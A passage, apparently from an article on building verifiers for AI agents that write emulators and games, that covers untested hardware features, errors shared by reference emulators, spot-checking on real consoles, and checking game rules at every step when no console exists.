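These tests use only one console, so they don't check the cable that links consoles for multiplayer games. They also leave out cartridges with extra sensors. Even specialists' emulators have gaps in such areas. At one stage, Alyosha reported that GBAHawk couldn't run a demo that sends video from one console to another, and that it failed a new test of an effect that makes moving objects look blocky.

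Mesen2 and mGBA may also share mistakes in situations that nobody has recorded on a console. More random tests won't reveal these, because the two emulators will keep agreeing. The designer could check a small random sample of the agreed answers on real hardware. If 300 sampled answers contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%.

The score also doesn't measure how well the emulator's code is designed. A later request to support the multiplayer cable would help test that.

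### Doing this without a console

Much of the design would work for a project with no physical machine to copy, such as a new strategy game. The verifier can supply the time and random numbers, so the same inputs always give the same result. It can also generate new maps and player actions after each submission, and run the game on a separate machine.

Without a reference, the verifier has to check rules instead of matching frames, and it should check them throughout the game. Che and colleagues point out that a game can break its rules and still end in a valid state, for example if a player spends gold they don't have and earns it back before the end. Their benchmark therefore checks the rules at every simulation step, and they tested the checker on deliberately broken programs.

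The designer could also write a slow, simple version of the game's most important rules and compare it with the agent's version. But if the two disagree, there is no console to check them against. Someone has to decide what the rule should be, add the decision to the specification and rescore the submissions that the old wording affected.
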